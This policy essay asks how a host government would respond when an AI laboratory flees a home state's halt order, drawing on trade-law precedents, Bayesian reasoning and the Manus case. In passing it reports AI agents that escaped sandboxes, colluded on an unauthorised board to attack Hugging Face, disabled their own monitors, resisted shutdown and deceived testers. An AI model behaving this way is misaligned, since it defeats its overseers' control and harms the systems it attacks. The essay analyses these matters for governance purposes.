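A minister who discounts the experts may still worry about an accident at home, and the Hugging Face breach is a real example. It took place between 11 and 13 July, during an OpenAI test of its agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's investigators thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test would score them.

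Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's August technical report shows that the company did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July. OpenAI is one of the richest AI companies and was working on its own premises. A team that had just fled would be running its system on unfamiliar machines, perhaps without some of the engineers who used to monitor it. The team could well take longer than a week to notice a problem, and the host's officials would probably learn of it even later.

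Still, the host would be nearest to the accident only in some ways. An agent attacking over the internet could run in Abu Dhabi and break into a bank in Frankfurt without damaging the Emirates. But the host would be more exposed in two other ways. The system would start inside one of its data centres, where it might find passwords and connections to neighbouring networks. Foreign governments would also blame the host for an accident that another state had predicted in writing, and a leader unmoved by talk of human extinction may care a good deal about that blame.

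Governments almost certainly noticed the breach, and Chinese officials seem to have studied it. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's internet regulator, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape sandboxes and attack real systems, Outlook India reported. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, also bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes it harder for Beijing to blame escapes on careless American companies.

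But a host could also draw the opposite lesson. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, it found the more tightly restricted American models less useful and turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Officials who already wanted AI of their own could see this as a reason to have more of it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the breach as a warning when it proposed international safety standards in September. OpenAI did not conclude that governments need a power to stop laboratories. It wanted each government to decide whether to adopt the standards, and it ruled out a licensing system or compulsory approval of models.

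### Would a host that feared AI honour the order?

A government can admit that AI is dangerous without accepting another government's order about it. Framework 3.0 gives a Chinese official grounds to refuse. Its list of safety risks includes countries using export controls to cut others off from chips and software, and an American halt order would come from the government whose chip controls best fit that description. OhmyNews reports that an appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides.

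China's diplomats say much the same in public. On 15 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). He also said that the United Nations should play the main role and that no single country or company could find effective solutions on its own, an objection that would apply to a halt order issued by one country.

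The US government has made this objection easier to raise. After the September summit, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", according to Stan. If the United States will not let foreigners limit its AI companies, it can hardly expect other countries to enforce American limits out of respect for its authority.

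Supporters of this view can reasonably answer that the host could examine the system and decide for itself that it does not want it, without obeying anyone and even while denouncing American arrogance. The order would then matter only as a sign that the home state was alarmed enough to bear the loss.

A host's confidence that it can control AI is a harder objection to answer. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters report, says that Chinese policymakers have generally treated AI as powerful but governable. Brian Tse, who runs the safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" and differ over how to frame and rank them. A host with that confidence might accept the whole warning and still take in the laboratory under strict supervision.

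The case for refusing shelter is strongest when the warning is about the particular system and suggests that supervision has already failed, for example because the model has repeatedly disabled its own monitors. A host can agree that AI is dangerous in general without believing this about a particular system. A Chinese official who had read all three versions of the framework would know that some models resist shutdown, but not whether this one does, and its makers would be telling him that it does not. He could ask Washington for the test results through the new channel. He could also have the system tested in China, but only after letting the team bring it in.

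## The view that interests would decide, whatever hosts believe

If a host must admit the team before it can test the system, its leaders must decide while they still know little about the danger. On a third view of what hosts would do, this hardly matters, because the leaders would decide by weighing what the laboratory could bring the country against what the home state could do to them. They would then form an opinion about the danger that fit their choice.

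The strongest argument for this view is that secret evidence and divided experts would let a minister reach either conclusion about the danger without feeling dishonest, while the country's gains and losses would be much easier to see.

### What a host would gain

The most obvious gain for a host is talent. Hindustan Times' *China's AI entrepreneurs are trying to leave the country* cites a study by Carnegie China, a think tank, of 10,280 researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Singapore, a city of 6 million people, was the fifth-largest destination for leading Chinese AI researchers who went on to postgraduate study, and many stay to work there. A fleeing frontier laboratory could bring a host many experienced engineers at once.

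They would also bring know-how, such as training methods, records of failed experiments and possibly a model's weights. Chinese authorities value these things enough that they passed laws this year banning the export of AI technologies, including frontier models and source code.

Investment is the gain Gulf governments have pursued most visibly. Abu Dhabi plans a five-gigawatt AI campus that should cost more than $30 billion, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026). The campus's first large cluster involves the local company G42, OpenAI, Nvidia and several others. So if Washington halted OpenAI, the Emirates would already have a business relationship with the company and a site where it could work.

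A host might also gain standing. Singapore's neutrality attracts companies from both sides of the US–China technology war, as Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026) describes, and travellers who land there see giant banners for Alibaba's AI models. Sheltering a laboratory from Washington would bring a host more attention, but it could also damage any reputation for neutrality the host had.

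### What a host could lose

When the United States is the home state, its best lever is its control of chip exports. The American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a similar requirement, except for certain preapproved entities. For the other five countries, the rule exempts shipments to US-based companies that meet reporting requirements. A laboratory that gave up its American headquarters to escape a halt order would lose that exemption when it needed new computers.

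When the Commerce Department reviews an application, it will consider how well the destination's government coordinates with it on enforcement. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* also reports that the department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. That threatens a host's access to the American market, including for exporters outside AI. Sanctions can be narrower, as with the November additions to the Entity List, which covered only Megaspeed and six related firms.

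Covert action is harder to illustrate, because governments deny it. The closest current example is US intelligence authorities' suspicion that a former Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. If true, it shows an intelligence service taking an interest in AI hardware, but not trying to stop a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a better precedent for sabotage. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. A state that really believed a foreign data centre held an uncontrollable AI might consider something similar.

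Singapore shows how the threat to chips affects a small state. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said on 16 November that Singapore would not condone firms using the country to breach foreign laws, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Yeo (2026), in *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*, reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong worried most about the chips that Singapore's own companies and data centres use. A week later Wong said, "We do not enforce America's export controls", but added that he did not want companies to use Singapore as a conduit around them. The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* also quotes him saying that Singapore had asked Washington for information and "not all of it was forthcoming". Singapore was thus helping to set up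 a way for the Americans to do their own enforcement, even though it had not received all the evidence it wanted.

### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to believe what suits one's aims. It differs from lying because the person sincerely holds the belief. In an experiment that the psychologist Ziva Kunda published in 1987, people read an article linking caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, while among men the amount made no difference. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can put together a case for it that looks reasonable to them.

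In her experiment, everyone read the same article, and opinions differed where the stakes differed. A researcher could look for the same pattern within one government by comparing officials who had seen the same file on a halted system. If the investment agency thought the danger exaggerated and the cybersecurity agency thought it serious, that would fit the pattern, although the agencies also hire people with different training, which could explain the difference.

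A change of mind would be stronger evidence. For example, officials might call a halt order a pretext, then announce that the danger is serious after the home state offers their government a large shipment of chips, with no new test results. Officials might also hold the two sides to unequal standards, such as by demanding raw logs from the home state while accepting the founders' slides.

All of this could be plain lying, however. To find out, a researcher would need records, such as minutes, messages or memoirs, that show whether officials said the same thing in private. Nobody has such records about a halt order. The answer also matters for safety, because a government that privately feared the system while publicly mocking the warning would probably still guard the data centre closely, but a government that had talked itself out of the fear might not.

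Motivated reasoning could also lead a host to believe the warning. A prime minister who had to refuse the team because his country needed American chips would find it more dignified to cite safety than American pressure, and might come to believe that safety was his reason.

### Manus

The clearest recent case of a home state pulling back an AI company that had moved abroad is Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as building websites. The case ran as follows:

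- **2022:** Xiao Hong founded the company in China.
- **Spring 2025:** Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in it. The US Treasury, which was enforcing new limits on American investment in Chinese AI, began to ask questions.
- **July 2025:** Manus closed its Chinese offices, laid off dozens of people and moved its core team to Singapore. Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026) explains the move as a way to avoid the Treasury's inquiry.
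- **29 December 2025:** Manus announced that it would join Meta, which paid more than $2 billion.
- **8 January 2026:** China's commerce ministry said it would investigate the sale.
- **March 2026:** Chinese regulators summoned Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing, then barred them from leaving the country.
- **27 April 2026:** China's state planning agency prohibited foreign investment in Manus and ordered the parties to undo the sale.

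The sources disagree about whether Beijing had agreed to the move. People familiar with the move told Reuters that Manus never sought approval, according to Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*, but Semafor says that the company reportedly received approval. If Semafor is right, Beijing objected only when Meta, an American company, bought Manus.

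The April order looked hard to enforce. Manus was by then a Singapore company with an American owner, and its staff had moved into Meta's offices there. AsiaOne's *Meta pokes holes in China's great AI firewall* noted that Facebook and Instagram do not operate in China, which limited what officials could threaten. But from the beginning of June Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, as The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reported. On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again. *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) quotes its only explanation, that it had "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world". The travel ban probably had a lot to do with the decision, since a company can hardly ignore a ban that keeps its two founders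 from going home.

Singapore had let Manus in, and it neither publicly defended the sale nor visibly helped Beijing undo it. It made no public comment until 6 July, when Chee Hong Tat, the minister for national development, said the government had not needed to comment because China had broken no Singaporean law. He said Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States. According to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026), he added that a technology company's home government, not Singapore, decides whether the company may leave.

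Chee's principle is better evidence of how Singapore avoids quarrels than of whom it would admit. Taken literally, it would decide the case of a halted laboratory, because Singapore would send the founders back to ask their own government. But Chee stated it at a Singapore–China forum, a month after Meta had started to separate itself from Manus, and Singapore had accepted Manus a year earlier without public fuss.

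Nobody in this dispute claimed that Manus's agent posed the kind of danger a halt order would address. Beijing was worried about losing technology and talent, so the case shows interests and home-state leverage working without any argument about AI safety. There is also a hint of motivated reasoning. Global Times, which often attacks American controls, rejected the charge that China was now claiming authority beyond its borders. It argued that Manus's early research and core data came from China, as The Indian Express' *Why China blocked Meta’s $2-bn deal for Manus AI* recounts. An American official could say much the same about a laboratory that left California. The editorial does not show whether the editors believed their argument or made it only because they needed one.

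Manus is an imperfect stand-in for a frontier laboratory. It had no model of its own and built its agent on Western ones, according to The Standard's *China blocks US$2 billion foreign acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026), so Singapore had much less to gain from keeping it than from keeping a frontier laboratory. Its founders also returned to Beijing when regulators summoned them. A team that had fled a halt order would know not to return, although the home state could still pressure relatives and colleagues who stayed behind.

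Chinese founders have kept leaving for Singapore since the Manus order, but more discreetly. Several recent arrivals told a journalist, in a report carried by Hindustan Times, that they would not go back, and cited reports that Chinese authorities had extended travel restrictions to the relatives of AI researchers. Money is also a strong draw, since American AI start-ups raised nearly $270 billion in the first quarter of 2026, more than 13 times as much as Chinese ones, according to a KPMG report cited by AsiaOne. A team fleeing an American order would be leaving that money behind, and its host might have to make up the difference.

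### Trump's threat against data centres abroad

The founders' presence in Beijing gave China leverage over Manus. The United States might gain similar leverage over a fleeing laboratory through the computers the laboratory would need. On 20 November 2026, Trump said he would penalise American companies that build data centres in other countries, because "China will take all of them", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026). He added that companies could still build abroad but would pay "a tremendous tax". He also said he had not yet told his staff, according to WFTV's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad*.

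This was more a threat than a plan. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) notes that Trump named no tax rate, timetable or legal authority, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

But suppose he carried it out. American companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty run data centres in many countries, which gives Washington some influence there. It could tell such a company not to rent computers to a halted team, and the company would have strong reasons to obey, regardless of what the host government wanted. If American companies stopped building abroad, a defector would at first find fewer computers to rent, which would help the home state. Over several years, though, hosts would probably build more data centres of their own, and the owners of those centres would have less reason to listen to Washington. David Bach,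 president of the Swiss business school IMD, told The National that unpredictable American policy was a risk for the Gulf but also "a tremendous opportunity".

The November chip rule gives Washington some control over computers it does not own. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the owner of a foreign data centre may need American permission for chips it has already installed if it starts renting more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule would cover a laboratory that moved its headquarters to China and rented a large cluster in Malaysia. It would not normally cover one that settled in Abu Dhabi, but Commerce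 could write a similar rule for laboratories under a halt order.

Washington formally repealed the Biden-era export control on model weights, which it had never enforced, rather than use the rule to tighten its control over them.

### Do states with similar interests act alike?

If interests explained everything, states with similar interests would behave similarly, and some do. The United States and China both try to keep their best AI technology at home, though they disagree about what AI threatens, and both lose some of it through Southeast Asia. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates both depend on American chips, and in November both promised to help protect American technology.

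Similar states have also acted differently. At the end of March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. France and Germany had the same European privacy law and much the same interest in using the product, but neither issued such an order. Governments have disagreed over larger dangers too, as when Germany closed its nuclear power stations and France kept its own.

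Someone who thinks interests decide can always look for a hidden difference, such as an election or a domestic company that stood to gain, and will usually find one. But interests identified after a decision can explain any decision, so a fair test would require ranking the likely hosts, before the order came, by what they stood to gain and lose.

Manus poses a subtler problem for the view. Beijing had the same interest in keeping the company in July 2025 as in January 2026, yet it acted only after the sale. The AsiaOne commentary suggests that officials had underestimated how valuable Manus was. If so, their interest had little effect until their belief about the company changed. Likewise, a host's interest in keeping a hostile AI off its own networks has little effect until officials believe the AI is hostile. The view that interests decide "whatever hosts believe" therefore requires the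 stronger claim that ministers would convince themselves the danger was small enough to accept the deal.

Interests may well decide the matter when the gains and costs of sheltering a project are very unequal. Singapore's need for American chips would probably outweigh anything its ministers thought about the order. A government already cut off from those chips and hostile to Washington would have less to lose, and might persuade itself that the system was safe.

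Belief is likely to matter most where a state's interests in sheltering a project and in halting it are nearly balanced, as they could be in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi has the money, the planned campus and the ambition to host a frontier laboratory, but the chips come from companies that need Washington's permission to send them. If the United States threatened only to delay some shipments, ministers might be unsure which choice served their interests. They would then have less reason to interpret the evidence to favor either choice, and convincing test results could decide the matter.

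## How a host could tell an honest safety order from a pretext

Ministers whose interests were that finely balanced would have to judge the order itself, without knowing the motives of the officials who signed it. Trade officials face the same problem. A government that bans a foreign product usually says it is protecting health or nature, while the exporters suspect it is protecting its own farmers or factories. World trade law has dealt with such disputes for decades, and a host could borrow much of its method.

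### Disguised restrictions on trade

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) now administers, forbids most import bans. Article XX makes exceptions for measures with certain aims, such as protecting human, animal or plant life or conserving natural resources that could run out. But a government may not apply such a measure as a means of "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or as "a disguised restriction on international trade" (quoted in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT*).

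Judges examine the aim of a measure before how the government has applied it. According to *Justifiable Reasons*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry (METI), the government that imposed the measure normally has to prove that it qualifies. If the aim is permitted but the application is unfair, the government may keep the measure but must apply it differently.

A 1989 US law barred shrimp imports from countries whose fishing fleets endangered sea turtles, so in practice exporters had to make their fishermen use nets with a device that lets turtles escape. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1997. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals in WTO disputes, accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate aim. According to the WTO's account, the United States lost because it discriminated. It had given countries in the western hemisphere,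 mainly in the Caribbean, money, technical help and extra time to fit the devices, but had not given the same to the four Asian countries. The United States kept the law, applied it more flexibly, and won when Malaysia challenged it again.

A GATT panel had been more suspicious in 1991, when it examined an American embargo on Mexican tuna caught in nets that also trapped dolphins. The panel reasoned that letting a country refuse goods merely because the exporter had different environmental policies would invite a flood of "protectionist abuses". GATT's members never adopted its report. An official who assumes that every American order is containment reasons much as the tuna panel did. The shrimp judges looked at how the United States had treated each country, which takes more work but makes it possible to distinguish a fair measure from an unfair one.

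A host could apply the shrimp test to the penalties behind a halt order. Suppose Washington cut chip exports to Malaysia for sheltering a halted laboratory but overlooked the same conduct in the United Arab Emirates. Safety could hardly explain the difference, because the system would be just as dangerous in either country.

### The hormone dispute

A host would also want to know what evidence a home state needs to justify a halt order. The European Communities, the forerunner of the European Union, banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained that science did not support the ban. A WTO agreement on food safety requires governments to base such measures on a risk assessment.

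The panel that first heard the case required proof that European officials had actually taken the studies into account. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected that requirement in its 1998 report. It looked instead for "a certain objective relationship" between the ban and a risk assessment, which could come from another country or an international organisation. The risk did not have to reach any minimum size, and a responsible government could act in good faith on the opinion of a minority of qualified scientists, especially where lives were at stake.

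The ban failed even this fairly generous test. Most of the studies the Europeans cited had concluded that the hormones were safe if farmers used them properly. Other studies showed that hormones can cause cancer, but the judges found them too general because they had not examined residues in the meat of treated cattle. The Europeans also argued that farmers might misuse the hormones without inspectors noticing. The judges agreed that a government may consider such risks, but found that the Europeans had not properly assessed them.

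A host's science adviser could put the same objections to a home state. Papers on AI systems that deceive their testers show only a general risk, so the adviser would want test results from the halted system and an assessment of how likely the team is to lose control of it at a new site.

The panel had also concluded that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade, noting that Europe had a beef surplus and let its pig farmers use carbadox, a feed additive and known carcinogen. The Appellate Body agreed that there was no good reason to treat the two products so differently, but it declined to infer a hidden motive and in effect treated the ban as an honest mistake. European beef producers were under the same ban as American ones, and the record showed deep public anxiety after scandals over smuggled veterinary drugs.

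The ruling did not end the dispute. CORDIS, the Commission's research news service, reported it as a victory in *WTO ruling in favour of EU position on hormones*, because the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three main conclusions. Europe kept its ban, and in July 1999 the Americans retaliated by withdrawing trade concessions worth $116.8 million, according to the European Commission's *WT/DS48*, a summary of the Canadian case. The parties were still before the Appellate Body in October 2008, according to The Cattle Site's *WTO Dispute on Hormone-treated Meat* (2008). A host that had to answer a fleeing laboratory within weeks could ask the judges' questions itself but could not wait for a ruling.

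### Why trade judges look at conduct

Judges decided both cases on the government's conduct. The condition in Article XX covers how a government applies a measure, and the food safety agreement covers how the measure relates to the evidence. Judges have good reasons to prefer these tests to tests of motive, since a legislature has hundreds of members with different motives, and officials who expect a lawsuit can write an innocent explanation into the file. A government would find it much harder to fake years of treating its own farmers the same as foreign ones.

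Motive still matters indirectly. The Appellate Body read the European record and took the public's anxieties seriously, but it gave more weight than the panel had to the fact that the ban also applied to Europe's own producers.

A selfish government could pass these tests if it behaved fairly and had good evidence, so they would be a poor way to reward honesty. But the host mainly needs to know whether the system is dangerous, and a good test result is just as informative about that when the government supplying it has something to gain.

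No court is likely to decide whether a halt order is a pretext, so the host would have to judge for itself. Article XX of the GATT covers restrictions on trade, but a halt order stops a company at home. If the home state punished a host with chip controls, it would probably claim the GATT's separate national security exception. The WTO's Appellate Body has also been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, because the United States blocked the appointment of judges.

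### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Fair conduct makes an order more believable, but the host still has to decide how dangerous the system is likely to be. Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a halt order it is:

chance of danger after the order = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the host's estimate, before the order, of the chance that the system is dangerous. The chance that the home state would issue the order is a if the system is dangerous and b if it is safe. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the reasoning works.

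Suppose the host's advisers initially put the chance that the system is dangerous at 10 percent. They believe the home state would order a halt to 80 percent of dangerous systems and 5 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 would be dangerous, and 80 of those would receive an order. Of the 900 safe systems, 45 would also receive one. So 80 of the 125 orders, or 64 percent, would concern a dangerous system.

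Now suppose the advisers suspect the home state of using safety as a pretext, and think it would stop half of all safe systems. They would then expect 450 orders against safe systems, so only 80 of 530 orders, or 15 percent, would concern a dangerous one. The order and the advisers' opinion of AI in general are the same as before, and only their opinion of the home state has changed.

The host can use a simple rule and shelter the team if the benefit is greater than the probability of danger times the loss, plus the penalties that the home state would impose. Suppose the benefit is 10, the loss is 50 and the penalties are 2, all in the same unit. The table adds a sceptical host, which trusts the home state completely but initially put the chance that the system was dangerous at only 0.5 percent.

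| Host | Chance of danger before the order | Chance of an order if the system is safe | Chance of danger after the order | Expected cost of sheltering | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 10% | 5% | 64% | 34 | Refuse |
| Suspicious | 10% | 50% | 15% | 9.5 | Shelter |
| Sceptical | 0.5% | 5% | 7% | 5.7 | Shelter |

A suspicious host sees the order as a pretext, while a host that doubts the danger sees it as an honest mistake and takes in the laboratory despite having nothing against the home state.

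With these stakes, a host refuses the team only if it puts the chance of danger above 16 percent, since (10 − 2) / 50 = 0.16. The suspicious host is so close to that line that it would refuse if it thought the home state would stop 45 percent of safe systems instead of 50. The sceptical host would refuse only if it thought the home state stopped no more than about 2 percent of safe systems, a reputation few governments could earn.

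Evidence about the system itself can persuade both hosts. Suppose a test result appears in 90 percent of dangerous systems and 10 percent of safe ones, and the host's own scientists can check it. It would raise the suspicious host's estimate from 15 to 62 percent and the sceptical host's from 7 to 42 percent, and both would then refuse. A home state that knows it faces sceptics should therefore spend less effort proving its sincerity and more showing its results.

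The formula also supports the American diplomats' argument that an order from a reluctant president deserves more attention. A government that stopped only 20 percent of dangerous systems but just 1 percent of safe ones would be a poor regulator, yet its orders would be slightly more believable than those the trusting host imagined. A host that was 10 percent sure a system was dangerous would be 69 percent sure after such an order.

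Real ministers would not do these sums, and motivated reasoning could bias their guess about the home state as easily as their guess about the system. The rule also has a moral gap, because the loss of 50 counts only harm to the host. If an escaped system did most of its damage abroad, a host could calculate correctly and still shelter a system that the rest of the world had good reason to want stopped.

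### Paying to be believed

A home state that could not share its evidence might still persuade a suspicious host by issuing an order that required sacrifices a government with selfish aims would not accept. The economist Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains the idea with an example about hiring. An able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Schooling takes the less able worker twice as much effort. If employers pay 2 to people with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else, the able worker enrols, because effort equivalent to 0.75 brings a gain of 1. The less able worker would need effort equivalent to 1.5 for the same gain and stays away. Employers can then identify the able workers by their diplomas, even if the courses taught nothing.

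The political scientist James Fearon applied similar reasoning to foreign policy in 1997. A leader who wants others to believe a threat can sink costs, for example by paying to move troops, or tie his hands by making a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. A halt order could do both. The home state would sink costs by giving up the laboratory's tax revenue and products, and it would tie its hands by passing a law that also required it to stop the next dangerous laboratory.

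The home state's sacrifice in issuing the order must be large enough to rule out a pretext but small enough that a needed order is still worthwhile. Suppose a needless order would gain the home state 3 units, perhaps by holding back a rival, while a needed one would also spare it a loss of 40. An order that requires a sacrifice of 1 is worth issuing in either case, so the host learns nothing from it. An order that requires a sacrifice of 10 is worth issuing only if the officials believe the danger is real.

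To show sincerity, a halt order must also harm the officials who decide on it. If a president closed a company whose owner had funded his opponents, the owner might lose billions and the president might welcome the loss. Even an order that harms the officials greatly shows only that they are sincere. Governments have made enormous sacrifices for false beliefs, so a sceptical host could respect the sacrifice and still think it mistaken.

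### Distrust of the messenger

Some hosts might discount the order because of who sent it. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal after learning that an adversary made it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described it in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991). In one study from this research, pedestrians in the San Francisco area heard a plan for deep cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. Ninety percent thought it even-handed or favourable to the United States when researchers credited it to Ronald Reagan, but only 44 percent did when they credited it to Mikhail Gorbachev.

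Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, tested the effect in an ongoing conflict. They showed Israeli Jews an actual Israeli peace plan, and those who believed Palestinians had written it liked it less than those who believed their own government had. In another study, Maoz and colleagues found that Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

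Political outlook mattered as well. When the researchers attributed a proposal to the dovish Israeli government of the time, Arabs and Jewish hawks thought it relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish doves did not. Officials in a host country could divide in the same way, with those who dislike the American administration suspecting a trick where their colleagues do not. A third study looked at how people interpret a proposal's terms, which may depend on who they think wrote them. A ministry might read "temporary suspension" in an American order as a permanent ban, but take the same words literally from a friendly government.

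These participants were judging offers of compromise, and a halt order is mostly a claim about a machine, so the results may not carry over fully. Some discounting of the order is also sensible, because the suspicious host in the table may be right that the home state often acts without good cause. But officials are mistaken to discount evidence they could check themselves. A log file that shows a model disabling its monitors is equally strong evidence whichever government sends it, if nobody has altered it.

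The remedy may be a different messenger. In the nuclear study, 80 percent approved of the plan when the researchers credited it to unnamed policy analysts, nearly as many as when they credited it to Reagan. A host that would dismiss a file from the US Commerce Department might read the same file if it came from Britain's AI Security Institute, or from scientists in Singapore and Beijing who know the testers' methods.

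### Bootleggers and Baptists

Usually several people want the same order for different reasons, though the three readings of an order tend to assume that a government has one motive. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the classic description in 1983, in an article about laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal whisky when the legal shops are shut. The Baptists give politicians a respectable argument, and the bootleggers quietly help get the law passed.

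A halt order could easily have both kinds of supporter. Engineers who had watched the system hide its actions would be the Baptists, and a competing laboratory that hoped to win the system's customers would be the bootlegger. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, finds a similar mixture of motives in AI policy generally. Officials may restrict foreign competitors because domestic firms press them to, because they want to change another government's behaviour, or because they sincerely fear for national security. Aaronson also describes policies that discriminate by accident, such as European and Indian privacy rules that can distort trade.

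If competitors would lobby for a halt order whether or not the system was dangerous, the home state will probably issue more needless orders, and the host should raise its figure for b. But the competitors' profits have no bearing on whether the system is dangerous.

### Features that should make an order more believable

A host can use the formula to rank the features of an order by how useful they are as evidence. A feature is more useful the more common it is in orders against dangerous systems compared with needless ones.

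The home state could make its order more credible by binding its other firms. A general rule, such as one stopping any model that had disabled its own shutdown script, would also apply to domestic rivals whose models did the same, which would remove most of the gain from using safety as a pretext. A host should check whether the rule would cover those rivals and the government's own military and intelligence agencies. The number of firms that had to stop is a poor test, because an honest government would stop only one if only one model had misbehaved. Orders issued under export law, like the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, are less convincing from the start, because export law is meant to restrict what foreigners can get.

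Sharing the evidence would probably help most, since it is the only one of these features that bears directly on whether the danger is real. But it is hard to do, because a full record of a model's hacking could teach others how to hack, and some of the evidence may come from spies. A milder version of this problem arose in the hormone case, where there was almost no evidence about one of the hormones, and the United States and Canada declined to submit the material they knew of because it was proprietary and confidential. A home state might avoid this problem by letting a few of the host's scientists test the system on the home state's premises without taking anything away.

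Outside inspectors could address the suspicion that the home state was secretly running the system itself. They could check that the data centre was idle or that its computers were doing other work. They could not prove that no copy of the weights existed, since a copy fits on a few hard drives. Still, a government that planned a takeover would take a risk by letting foreigners inspect the building.

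Giving up its lead in AI would be the largest sacrifice a government could make to show that its order was honest. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A government that accepted that loss would be hard to accuse of containment. But a host that waited for such a sacrifice would reject most honest orders. A sincere government could reasonably refuse to fall behind, particularly if it thought its rival was more careless, and it could stop one of several laboratories without giving up its lead. The absence of the sacrifice would therefore be very weak evidence of a pretext.

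A state using safety as a pretext could easily imitate any one of these features in some form. Its officials can publish a selective summary and call it evidence, or invite inspectors from a close ally. Imitation becomes harder the more of these features an order combines and the more the host can check with its own people.

### A joint halt

The six-month estimate comes from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under the treaty, the United States and China would stop the AI race together and bring in other countries afterwards. MIRI is an American group that believes superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes people at all mental tasks, would probably kill everyone if companies built it with present methods.

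The draft prohibits training a model with more than 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. These limits are low. MIRI's *Summary* notes that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, starting with GPT-4. Countries would have to move into monitored buildings any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve each monitored run. The draft also restricts research on better training methods, because they let people do more with fewer chips.

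Two of the draft's features resemble the trade-law approach. It relies on physical inspection, on the assumption that each side will suspect the other of hiding chips. It also treats any training that breaks the limits without permission as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says the training was for.

A joint halt has many of the features that make an order believable. It binds both leaders and their companies, it lets in the inspectors most eager to catch cheating, and neither side can use it to overtake the other. Suppose the suspicious host thinks each government would support a needless halt in half of all safe cases. If the two decided independently, both would do so in only a quarter of safe cases, and both would act in 64 percent of dangerous ones. The host's estimate of the danger would rise from 15 to 22 percent, and its expected loss from sheltering the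 project would rise from 9.5 to about 13, so it would refuse to shelter the project.

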